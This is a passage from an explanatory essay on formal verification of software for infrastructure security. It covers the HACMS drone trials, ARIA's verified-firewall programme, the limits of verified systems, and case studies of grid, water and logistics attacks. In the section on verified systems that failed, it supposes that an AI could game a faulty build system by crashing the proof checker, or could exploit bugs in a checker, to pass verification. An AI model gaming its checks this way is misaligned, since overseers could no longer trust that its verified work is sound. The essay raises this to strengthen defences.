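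In their threat model, Fisher and colleagues assumed that attackers had complete knowledge of the system but no physical access to it, and that the hardware worked correctly. They chose remote attacks because one person can attack many vehicles at once over a wide area, whereas a physical attack on that scale takes far more resources. The same reasoning applies to substations and pumping stations.

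In the first phase, the builders rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language designed to make memory errors impossible. They proved that the quadcopter was free of such errors, that it discarded malformed or unauthenticated messages, and that any genuine message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team had another six weeks with the source code and could not break in by radio.

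In a harder test during the second phase, the red team started with full administrator control of one software compartment on the aircraft. The builders had used seL4 to isolate this compartment, which ran unverified camera software on Linux. After six weeks the attackers had not got out of it or disturbed anything else on either aircraft. In one test they attacked from the compartment while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. DARPA ran a similar test on the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board.

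In the third phase, the attacks came through maintenance and the supply chain. One was an attempt to spread a virus from an infected device plugged into the helicopter's USB socket, and the other was an attempt to change the route using camera software that had been malicious from the start. Both failed. By then the helicopter also had a geofence, a small program, proved correct, that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area. The geofence is a runtime monitor like the one on the water tank, and seL4 protected it from tampering.

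The builders did not verify everything, and they verified less of the helicopter than of the quadcopter.

| Part | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, mission computer | seL4, verified | seL4, verified |
| Operating system, flight computer | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, unverified |
| Flight-control code | All rewritten in Ivory | Outer control loops and input/output rewritten in Ivory |
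| Camera software | Unverified, isolated by seL4 | Unverified, isolated by seL4 |
| Tool that assembles the system | Mostly unverified | Mostly unverified |

Cofer and colleagues kept VxWorks because the helicopter's flight computer needed it. They considered this acceptable because the mission computer, running seL4, stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The code in Ivory also has a weaker guarantee than the kernel, since a program without memory errors can still crash an aircraft. The builders proved full correctness only for selected parts, such as the kernel and the geofence. For the quadcopter as a whole, they proved properties of memory and messages, but not stable flight.

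In its final report, the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and reported no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed. Professional attackers had easily beaten the original vehicles with the same kind of access, so the comparison is informative, although one team's failure over six weeks does not show that nobody could succeed. These accounts come from the people who funded, managed and built the programme. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* adds that DARPA chose HACMS in 2023 as its most impactful programme from ten years earlier, and Kathleen Fisher, who led it, was ARIA's incoming chief executive by November 2025. An independent repetition would be stronger evidence than another endorsement from either agency.

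### A verified firewall for infrastructure links

A power company cannot easily do what Boeing did. It has a great deal of old code that it can rarely switch off, and Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code because someone first has to work out what it was meant to do. Ammann's call for proposals therefore favours components that an operator can add to old equipment. The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed in his interview with ARIA is one such component.

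Suppose a control room sends commands to a substation over the internet. A small device at the control room encrypts each message and attaches a code that only someone with the secret key can compute. A second device at the substation checks the code and discards any message that fails. The old equipment behind it may have many bugs, but an attacker on the internet cannot send it the messages that would trigger them.

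The devices must not have such bugs themselves, and they are simple enough that proving this is realistic. Much of the work is in verifying the parser, the routine that turns incoming bytes into data. DARPA attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers. The proof has to show that, for any input, the parser either reads it correctly or rejects it.

ARIA has not published a full design for the firewall, but Ammann's call includes example targets that would supply parts of it. One is the software that manages a network of WireGuard connections, a common kind of encrypted link. Its proof would show that each device can find and reach only the devices the operator's policy allows, including after the operator cancels a stolen laptop's access. The proof would assume that the encryption works. Another example is a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log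 in to remote machines. Its threat model allows an attacker to send the server any bytes.

The firewall does not check whether authentic commands are safe, and neither did the HACMS software. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash, and they saw no straightforward defence if an attacker took over that user's identity. That assumption is reasonable for a military drone, whose operator may need to destroy it. A water company, however, can list commands that nobody should ever give, such as filling a tank above its rim, and a monitor behind the firewall can refuse them.

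A firewall also cannot guarantee that messages get through, because an attacker can flood the connection and cut the substation off. The HACMS aircraft had a planned response to losing contact with the ground, and a substation would need one that keeps the power on.

### ARIA's building teams and red team

Ammann's cybersecurity scheme resembles HACMS, but ARIA's builders work in eight-week sprints, whereas the HACMS builders had 18 months for each phase. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving it secure against a stated threat model. One central red team, which can watch the work throughout, then attacks the component for a week and reports what it tried and what succeeded. In the last week, the builders study the report and agree their next target with ARIA.

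The red team looks for gaps in the specification and for assumptions that fail once the component is in use. ARIA also requires the builders to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for these gaps too. ARIA's red team has one week to attack, while the HACMS attackers had six weeks, but it can prepare during the build and has to use AI. Surviving one sprint would be weaker evidence of security than surviving the HACMS attacks, though surviving several sprints against improving attackers might be stronger.

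ARIA planned to start the first sprint on 1 September 2026, which puts the first week of attacks in the middle of October.

The budgets show how much labour ARIA expects AI to save. Ammann expects a typical team to have two to four people, who can put in at most five person-years over the scheme's 15 months. That is less than a quarter of the labour that seL4 took, including work on its tools. She also expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing, which over seven sprints would come to about half of a typical grant.

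### What AI could prove by 2026

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* and the call both cite a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues. Off-the-shelf language models were given a specification and had to write a program and a proof that the program met it. The benchmark used three languages for writing verified programs, and the models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually leaves more of the steps to the proof's author. These figures are for 2025 models and do not cover the work of deciding what the specification should be, since the benchmark supplied it.

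Early in 2026 the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving to translate zlib into Lean. zlib is a compression library found in virtually every computer. The AI also proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. Ammann's essay does not give the size of the translation, the computing cost or the hours people spent on it. Without those figures, nobody can compare the effort with seL4's two to three person-years per thousand lines.

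The zlib theorem also shows that the protection a proof provides depends on which property someone chooses to prove. A program that copies every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem without compressing anything. The theorem covers only files that the compressor produced, whereas an attacker would send the decompressor a malformed file. Defending against that requires a separate guarantee about arbitrary input, like the one in the SSH example.

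Ammann cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, as evidence of how fast AI writes ordinary code. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a task estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Nobody proved the result correct. If AI produces unverified code faster than it produces proofs, the verified share of the world's software could shrink even as proofs get easier to produce. For defence, the size of that share matters less than whether it includes the kernels and firewalls that confine all other software.

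Ammann worries that the small program meant to check the AI's proofs could have a bug. An AI that searches for anything the checker will accept may find such a bug before it finds a valid proof, so one of her example targets is a checker that has itself been proved sound.

### Where verified systems have failed

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for defects in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data consistent across several servers even when messages are lost, and IronFleet and Verdi also handle server crashes. Software that does this is notoriously hard to write correctly.

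They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the most complicated part and the main thing the developers had proved, although Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs there. Mature unverified systems of the same kind had many protocol bugs. The 16 lay around the edges of the proofs:

- Eleven were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, disk and memory.
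- Three were in the tools that run the proof checker.
- Two were in the specifications.

Some of the shim bugs would have been useful to an attacker. In Verdi, a client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of the data it requested, and the server would run both commands. Another Verdi bug crashed the leading server when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The crash happened in code generated from the verified part. The proof was correct about the code's output but did not cover its memory use. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never duplicates messages, but the shim used one that does.

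The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build system. It reported success if the program that searches for proofs crashed, so a crash would let any program pass, even one that asserted something false. Human programmers might have triggered this bug by accident, but an AI trained to get programs past that build system could have earned its reward by causing crashes. Dalrymple expects a proof checker's feedback to be much harder to exploit than ordinary tests, but that will be true only if the software around the checker is sound too.

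Three research prototypes are a small sample, but tests of compilers showed the same pattern. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its output does what the source code requires. John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs. Those in CompCert were in a part nobody had yet verified and in its model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, he had found none in CompCert's verified middle stages, though every other compiler he tested had bugs in its middle stages.

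### Specifications that miss what people meant

Both specification bugs would have let a faulty program pass verification. IronFleet's servers removed duplicate requests, as most users would expect, but the specification did not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed every check. If a water company's servers had the same fault, a command to add 10 cm of water could take effect twice even though the system's proof was valid.

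IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that, as they understood it, the guarantee they had proved did not include handling each request exactly once. So two groups of experts understood the same guarantee differently. The other error was a slip in one of Chapar's example programs. A test meant to check that a photo had arrived instead checked the message announcing the photo. The program had already read that message, so the test could never fail.

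A proof checker cannot find mistakes like these, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking the program on purpose. If the proof still passes after someone disables a feature, the specification probably doesn't require it. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet and rediscovered the missing requirement, after an average of 18 attempts in one function and about 8,000 in another. This works only for features that already exist, so it cannot reveal a danger that neither the programmer nor whoever wrote the specification thought of.

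Some proofs cover only the design of a program, not its code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* points out that a team can verify a protocol's design and then make mistakes when writing the code. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in making this point, but a buyer should still ask whether a "verified" product has a proof about its code or only about its design.

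### Faults and leaks below the software

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert assume that the processor behaves as its model predicts, but real chips sometimes do not. Heat, age or radiation can flip a bit in memory, which could give the web page access to the valve. Attackers can sometimes cause faults deliberately, for example by disturbing the power supply or by accessing neighbouring memory cells many times in quick succession. Running two processors and comparing their answers catches most random faults but may not stop an attacker.

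A side channel leaks information through something the proof's model leaves out, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it draws. If checking a guess at a secret key takes slightly longer when more of the guessed digits are right, an attacker can time many guesses and work out the key piece by piece. A correct proof that the program returns only "accepted" or "rejected" would not prevent this attack. A water company may not mind if outsiders learn its tank levels, but it has to keep the firewall's key secret, because anyone with the key can send commands that pass as authentic.

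HACMS excluded hardware attacks, and Ammann's call leaves side channels out of the threat model for one of its example targets, a server for encrypted web connections. She wants proofs to extend through the compiled program to the chip, but acknowledges that this is not yet feasible. Manufacturers typically describe their processors in hundreds of pages of prose that is ambiguous in places, so a proof often has no precise specification to start from.

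Attackers can also avoid the need for a technical flaw by tricking an employee into giving up a password, exploiting a badly configured system or corrupting a supplier's product. Ammann excludes these methods from "pure cyber" attacks, and estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks. Isolation can still limit the damage from the excluded methods, as it did when the helicopter's camera software arrived already compromised.

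### Less to trust, and easier to inspect

Defenders of verification accept that something always remains unproved, but they reply that a proof leaves people with less to trust and, as with the water tank, a list of what remains. A fault in almost any line of an ordinary system might let an attacker in, whereas someone inspecting a verified system can concentrate on the specification, the assumptions, the hardware, the proof checker and the code that connects the verified part to everything else. Ammann argues that extending proof to each further layer removes whole classes of attack at once, instead of one bug at a time.

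The study by Fonseca and colleagues supports this reply, even though it is also the best evidence of defects. The faulty components were usually only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of what the systems' users had to trust. The researchers then built a testing kit aimed at those components, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed the kit after finding the bugs, so it might do less well on a new system. Even so, testers of a verified system have a short list of places to start, which testers of an ordinary program lack.

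Shrinking the trusted part does not reduce the danger in proportion, because attackers will concentrate on it too. Ammann expects AI to make attacks on the lower layers easier. A flaw in a widely used kernel would affect every system built on it, though a single repair could protect them all.

Few people can inspect a formal specification. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. A correct compiler is easy to describe, since its output must do what the source code requires, but Fisher and colleagues know of no concise way to specify a correct microkernel. Ammann is funding tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, so that they can check a specification without reading the proof. A water company will still need specialists to tell it whether the specification covers the attacks it fears.

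## Which failures in power, water and logistics it would have stopped

Investigations of past failures in power, water and logistics show which attacks a company has most reason to fear. A proof could have helped in two ways. A verified controller might have refused the command that did the damage, or verified software, such as a firewall or an isolating kernel, might have kept the intruder from sending it. Whether a cheaper measure would have worked as well also matters, because a company that neglected it might have neglected more expensive verification too.

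### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They struck all three within half an hour by remotely opening circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect part of a network. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that the companies believed the intruders had already obtained genuine login details. The American investigators relied on interviews with staff and could not examine the technical evidence themselves.

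The attackers cut the power by operating the control system directly, as an employee would. They used malware to get into the companies' computers, by emailing infected documents to office staff, and to delay repairs. The remote connection to the control network apparently required only a password. Some early reports blamed the malware for the outage, but *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, concludes that the malware could not have caused it.

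A verified firewall would have let these commands through, because they came from genuine accounts. A verified monitor with the right specification could have done better. It could limit how many customers remote commands can disconnect in an hour unless someone at the substation confirms. The monitor would have to let engineers open breakers to repair lines, but no ordinary repair requires disconnecting 30 substations, as the attackers did at one company. Operators occasionally have to disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the grid, so the designers would need an emergency exception and would have to show that an intruder could not use it.

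The attackers would also have tried to remove the monitor. They had corrupted the built-in software of communication devices at the substations, and they might have corrupted an unprotected monitor too. A limit on mass disconnection, running on a verified kernel, could therefore have prevented most of the outage. A second login check, such as a code from a separate device, would have cost far less, but it might not have been enough, since E-ISAC and SANS think the attackers may have been inside the networks for six months or more.

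E-ISAC and SANS add that these companies were attractive targets because their networks were automated enough for someone to open breakers in many substations remotely. Staff restored the power within several hours by operating equipment manually. Both facts are a problem for any proposal to put more of the grid under software control. The attack depended on remote-controlled breakers, and recovery would have taken longer if staff had forgotten how to work without the software. CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

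### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska linked the attacks to a group within Russia's security service, while two private security firms named a different group.

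At the farms, the attackers disabled the equipment that distribution companies use to monitor and control each site, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

Every farm had a remote-access device that was reachable from the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Much of the equipment behind it still had its factory password, and the attackers used one such password to load corrupted software onto controllers. Some of the controllers could check new software for the manufacturer's digital signature, but nobody had turned the check on, and it had a known flaw that would have let attackers bypass it. Verification could have ruled out the flaw, but owners would still have had to turn the check on. A manufacturer could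 do more good by making the check compulsory than by proving that an optional one works.

The attackers had been in the large heating plant's network for some time before they tried to erase its data. Commercial security software that had no formal guarantee detected and blocked the attempt.

The attackers caused more disruption at a smaller plant that heats about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that they reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. They explored the plant's network for a week, then stopped several controllers and locked them with passwords. The steam turbine and part of the water treatment shut down. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.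 The plant at first blamed maintenance contractors working there.

Verifying the programs on those controllers would not have made them any harder for the attackers to stop. Stopping the turbine might not have violated a safety specification, because a stationary turbine is usually safe. It would have violated a specification that required the plant to keep supplying heat, but a controller cannot meet that specification while it is switched off.

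Verification might have helped more with the mobile network. The distribution company required its own messages to pass through a serial link, which limits what an intruder can send. But it had set no rules for the administrative interface of the wind farm's router, and the intruders went through the router. The network then let any device contact any other. CERT Polska found this setting common in Poland and believes it is widely used abroad.

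A network proven to enforce its access policy, as ARIA proposes for WireGuard, would have blocked this route if the policy had separated wind farms from heating plants. But anyone who had thought to write that rule could have changed the setting instead. The proof would be more useful later, to keep the rule in force while engineers add and replace thousands of devices.

### The Iberian blackout, 2025

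The costliest of the three power failures, which cut all power to mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, was not an attack. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, and that full restoration took 16 and 12 hours respectively. According to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, the board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, said that nothing in its findings indicated a cyberattack.

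The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. On an alternating-current grid, some power moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Engineers call this reactive power, and a surplus of it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce it. Generators can absorb it, and so can large coils called shunt reactors. If the voltage rises past a set level, generators disconnect to protect themselves. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how this set off a cascade:

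1. A generator disconnected because the voltage was too high.
2. The grid lost the reactive power that this generator had been absorbing, and some lines carried less power than before.
3. Both changes raised the voltage further, so more generators disconnected.

Between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17, about 2,000 megawatts of generation, equal to roughly 8 per cent of the load that Spain later lost, disconnected in three main steps. Four seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Automatic defences cut off customers to save the grid, which helps when there is too little power but does not lower high voltage.

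Several protections against high voltage were missing or too slow. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than they were supposed to. Spain also allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the voltage had little room to rise before generators disconnected.

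Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had argued that some generators failed to provide the voltage control that regulations required. According to pv magazine, the expert panel's report spread the responsibility across the operator, the generators and the regulations, and found that operators could not see in real time how large their shortfall of reactive power was.

A controller that switched the reactors automatically might have stopped the cascade, but it would not have needed a proof or any AI. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the recommended remedies as technology that operators can already deploy.

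Attempting a proof could still have helped before the event. If their model was accurate, engineers who tried to prove that no cascade could start from any permitted voltage would have failed, and the failure would have pointed to the narrow margin. Testing one power station at a time could easily have missed the danger, because it came from how the stations affected one another.

With a less accurate model, the engineers might have completed a proof that did not hold for the real grid. Many generators had protection settings that differed from the official requirements, and small solar installations on homes also disconnected. A model built from those requirements would have left out these disconnections, so it would not have covered everything the Spanish grid could do.

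The specification could also have failed to cover the problem. Earlier that day, the French and Spanish operators had dealt with oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid. Their standard measures damped the swings but also raised the voltage. A controller verified against a specification that covered only oscillations could have raised the voltage in the same way, and its proof would still have been valid.

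### Dalrymple's case for guaranteed AI in grids

Five weeks after the blackout, Dalrymple used it in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) to argue for AI with guarantees in electricity grids. He notes that grid operators pay power stations to run below full output so that they can respond quickly if supply or demand changes. Because operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, they keep large reserves and waste some renewable energy. An AI system, he says, could forecast more often, choose better times to charge and discharge batteries, and respond to a fault in milliseconds.

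Dalrymple thinks the main obstacle is trust rather than ability. He raises the usual objection that testers cannot try every combination of conditions, and adds that the repairs they make after a failed test can cause new failures. For instance, if an AI wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high, engineers might forbid it to do so, and then it could not shut the station down in an emergency. Tests also do not set a limit on the risk in untested conditions, whereas nuclear safety rules often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. He proposes applying guaranteed safe AI to the grid, with a monitor that keeps checking the model of the grid against the real grid.

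The Iberian findings support his complaint about testing, since the blackout came from a combination of factors, but they support his diagnosis less well. He wrote while the investigation was still under way, and passed on the Spanish experts' suspicion that fluctuating renewable supply and poor synchronisation were to blame. He therefore proposed better use of storage and closer control of frequency, but the Spanish grid failed because its voltage was too high. One of his sample requirements, "never let voltage drop below X level", would not have covered this. It was only an illustration, and a full specification would include an upper limit too, but it is a reminder that people write specifications around the failures they have in mind.

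Dalrymple's other example is the substation fire that closed Heathrow Airport for a day in March 2025 and led to more than 1,300 cancelled flights. He suggests that AI could watch for early signs of transformer failure, such as ageing oil. Such a system would not need a proof, because the worst result of a false alarm is an unnecessary inspection. But it might not have prevented the fire. Britain's National Energy System Operator later found that a 2018 test had already detected high moisture in the equipment that failed, and that the grid company had not acted on it properly.

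The economic case is separate from the defensive one and may partly conflict with it. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7bn for 2022/3, while Dalrymple gave a current figure of over £3bn a year. Both are total costs, so neither shows how much AI could save. Much of the saving would come from keeping less in reserve, but reserves help against failures that nobody has modelled.

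Suppose a grid keeps 1,800 megawatts in reserve, and a verified controller shows that 1,200 is enough for every failure in its model. The operator releases the other 600 to save money. If an attacker then suddenly disconnects 1,500 megawatts in a way the model doesn't include, the remaining reserve can't cover a loss that the original reserve would have. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the operator to keep some of the spare reserve, though the operator would then save less.

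ARIA's projects have not yet shown whether the approach works on a grid. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 reports no results from the energy or supply-chain projects that ARIA funded in 2025. HASH's models of pharmaceutical supply chains are a reasonable start on a world model, but they do not show that a controller based on them would be safe, or better than current practice. ARIA also funded researchers at AstraZeneca to simulate the manufacture of biological medicines, which could make production more reliable but does not test defences against intruders.

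Ammann acknowledges that finding a direct, closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be practical. She favours certificates that AI finds, such as the barrier certificates described earlier. She also envisages two kinds of product, a controller that acts by itself, with a monitor and a backup, and a planning tool that gives people recommendations with guarantees attached. Companies might adopt the planning tool sooner because people keep the final decision. However, it would do little against an attack like the one in Ukraine, because the attackers would have opened the breakers despite its recommendation to keep them closed.

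### Aliquippa and Oldsmar

In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took control of a booster station that served two townships near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The attackers broke into a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps and valves. They left a message on its screen saying it was a target because an Israeli company had made it. The water authority disconnected the system and switched to manual operation, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023). WaterISAC (2023), the American water industry's threat-sharing body, relayed the authority's statement that there was no known risk to drinking water.

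The group compromised at least 75 such controllers in the United States by January 2024, 34 of them in water and wastewater. CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023, updated December 2024) reports that the controllers were connected to the internet with the factory password or no password. The attackers replaced the control programs with empty ones, then changed settings so that the owners could not easily reconnect.

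The attackers would have erased a verified control program along with the rest. Verified login software would not have kept them out either, because the factory password still worked. A controller that accepted only programs signed by its owner would have resisted the attack, and a proof could show that nobody can bypass the signature check. But the owners would have had to set up and protect a signing key, and owners who had not changed the factory password might not have done that. The cheapest fix is probably for the manufacturer to make a controller that won't run until its owner sets a new password.

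The reported attack at Oldsmar, Florida, might seem a better case for verified controllers. On 5 February 2021, the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) at the town's water plant jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to the county sheriff. The plant uses small amounts of lye to control acidity, but that much would be dangerous. An operator noticed the change and corrected it at once. At the time, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* attributed the event to unidentified intruders who had gained access to the control system.

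There may have been no intrusion. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, later called it a "non-event" and thought the employee who caught the change had probably made it by mistake. The FBI said in April 2023 that it had found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to Bay News 9 (2023). CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), a study of public information for a US programme on industrial cybersecurity, still treats it as an intrusion. The FBI's statement is stronger evidence because the bureau investigated the case itself.

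A verified monitor would have refused the setting of 11,100 whether an intruder or a tired employee entered it. That is an advantage over a firewall, which has to tell the two apart and would not have stopped the employee. But an unverified fixed limit on the dose would also have refused the setting. The plant also had acidity alarms, which Braithwaite said in 2021 would have alerted staff in time, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2021).

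WaterISAC highlighted official advice to install safety systems that physically prevent dangerous conditions even when an attacker controls the software. For example, if a plant treats 1,000 litres of water a minute and its lye pump can deliver at most 150 grams a minute, the lye concentration cannot exceed 150 milligrams per litre, whatever anyone enters at the keyboard. WaterISAC noted that these systems particularly suit small water companies, which may have few cybersecurity staff.

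The small pump is not quite enough, because if someone cuts the flow of water to 100 litres a minute and leaves the pump running, the concentration rises to 1,500 milligrams per litre. An engineer trying to prove the plant safe would find this, because the proof would fail at low flows. The engineer could then add a mechanical switch that stops the pump when the flow drops. As with the float in the water tank, the proof would help the engineer choose the right physical protection, and an intruder who could falsify the sensors would gain little.

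### Colonial Pipeline, Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover

Security engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and networks that run physical equipment, to distinguish them from office systems. The best-known attacks on logistics disabled office systems, and the physical equipment then stopped because companies could not run it safely or usefully.

In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee that they had entered through an old remote-access account protected only by a password. The company itself shut down the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading, and began restarting it five days later. It paid a ransom of about $4.4m. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls.

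A verified pipeline controller would not have prevented the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. A proof that nothing could pass from the office network to the control network might have prevented it, because the company could then have kept the fuel moving while it dealt with the office computers. But CNN reported that Colonial was also worried about being unable to bill its customers. If so, it might have shut the pipeline even if it knew the control network was safe.

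In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software and erased computers around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military and said it was targeting Ukraine, so the Danish shipping company Maersk was probably hit by accident. Maersk put its losses at $250m to $300m. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that staff working by hand had kept the fall in shipping volume to about 20 per cent.

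NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, and partly by reusing passwords it found on infected machines. A proof could have ruled out the flaw but would not have stopped the malware from using the passwords. A kernel like seL4 could, in principle, have confined the accounting program, as it confined the malicious camera software in the HACMS trials. But Maersk would have had to confine its office software this way across a whole network of ordinary Windows computers. Installing Microsoft's patch and separating the Ukrainian office's network from the rest of the company's would have been much easier.

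Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, shut down its systems after an attack at the end of August 2025. It stopped production for more than a month and began a phased restart on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9bn and said the attack had affected more than 5,000 organisations. It warned that the total could be higher if the attack had significantly damaged operational technology. Weeks without production were therefore enough to cause the estimated loss, even without significant damage to factory equipment.

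Dalrymple hopes that AI with guarantees could manage stock and deliveries during a shortage and stay close to the best possible result. This might have helped some of Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers limit the damage by finding other customers, although a firm that makes seats for a single model has few alternatives. At the company under attack, the planning software would probably have run on the kind of office systems that were down.

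### The pattern across the cases

The table treats the two kinds of Polish site separately, because the attackers did different things at each.

| Event | What went wrong | Harm | Would a verified controller have prevented it? | Would verified software have prevented it? | Simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Intruders used staff logins to open breakers | 225,000 customers without power for hours | Mostly, with a limit on mass disconnection | Not alone, but it could protect the limit | Second login check |
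| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Intruders disabled remote-control equipment | Damaged equipment, no lost generation | No | Partly, by checking updates | New passwords, compulsory update check |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | Intruders stopped controllers | Turbine stopped, customers unaffected | No | Possibly, by enforcing a network policy | New passwords, separation between sites |
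| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Voltage rose and generators disconnected | Up to 16 hours without power, billions of euros, at least eight deaths | Possibly, with an accurate model | No | Automatic reactors, wider voltage margin |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | Intruders took over a controller | Manual operation, no known risk to water | No | Possibly, by rejecting unsigned programs | New password, no direct internet connection |
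| Oldsmar, 2021 | Someone entered a dangerous dose | None | Yes | Not if an employee entered it | Fixed or physical limit on the dose |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Criminals attacked office systems, company shut pipeline | About five days' closure, $4.4m ransom | No | Possibly, by proving the networks separate | Second login check |
| Maersk, 2017 | Malware erased office computers | Up to $300m | No | In principle | Software repairs, separate networks |
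| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Attack on company systems stopped production | £1.9bn across the UK economy | No | Unclear | Unclear |

(The figures for deaths and economic damage in the Iberian blackout are Dalrymple's.)

A verified controller would clearly have stopped only the Oldsmar incident, in which nobody was harmed and there may have been no attack. It might also have prevented the outages in Ukraine and Iberia, but only if its designers had chosen the right limit or modelled the grid accurately. Verified software could have helped in more of the cases, but in most of them the owner had not set the rule that the software would have protected.

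Of the six confirmed attacks (counting Poland as one), at least four relied on remote access or equipment that required no more than a password. A water company with a small budget should therefore change its passwords, add a second login check and take its controllers off the internet before it pays for proofs. The cases also support keeping staff who can run operations manually, as they did in Ukraine, at Aliquippa and at Maersk.

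These nine cases are weak evidence about future attacks. The sample is small, and the cases are well known and were chosen partly because somebody investigated them. Attacks that a good defence stops at the start rarely get a long public report. More importantly, past attackers used easy routes because those were open. Someone who can log in with a factory password has no reason to spend months looking for a software flaw. Once companies close the easy routes, attackers will need the harder ones, and AI may make those easier to use, as the intrusions by AI agents in 2026 suggest. Verification could then matter much more than it would have in these cases.

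The attacks on physical controllers were also mild compared with those that verified controllers are meant to prevent. The worst cut off power for a few hours. These attacks show how intruders got in, but they are little help in judging how a verified controller would perform during an attack meant to kill people or keep a country without electricity for weeks.

In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers, the plant's equivalent of a backup controller, which exist to shut it down before an explosion or a toxic gas leak. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' software and were discovered because they accidentally triggered a shutdown. A proof could have excluded that flaw, so this is a stronger case for verified software than any in the table. But the controllers also had a simpler protection, a physical key switch that could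 block changes to their programs, and someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

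## Biosecurity, where the domain is hardest to bound

Biosecurity, the effort to stop dangerous organisms and toxins from causing harm by accident or attack, is a hard test for an approach that needs a bounded domain. Engineers can usually write down what the equipment in power stations and water plants can do, because people designed it. This is harder for the human body and most of the viruses that infect it, which nobody designed.

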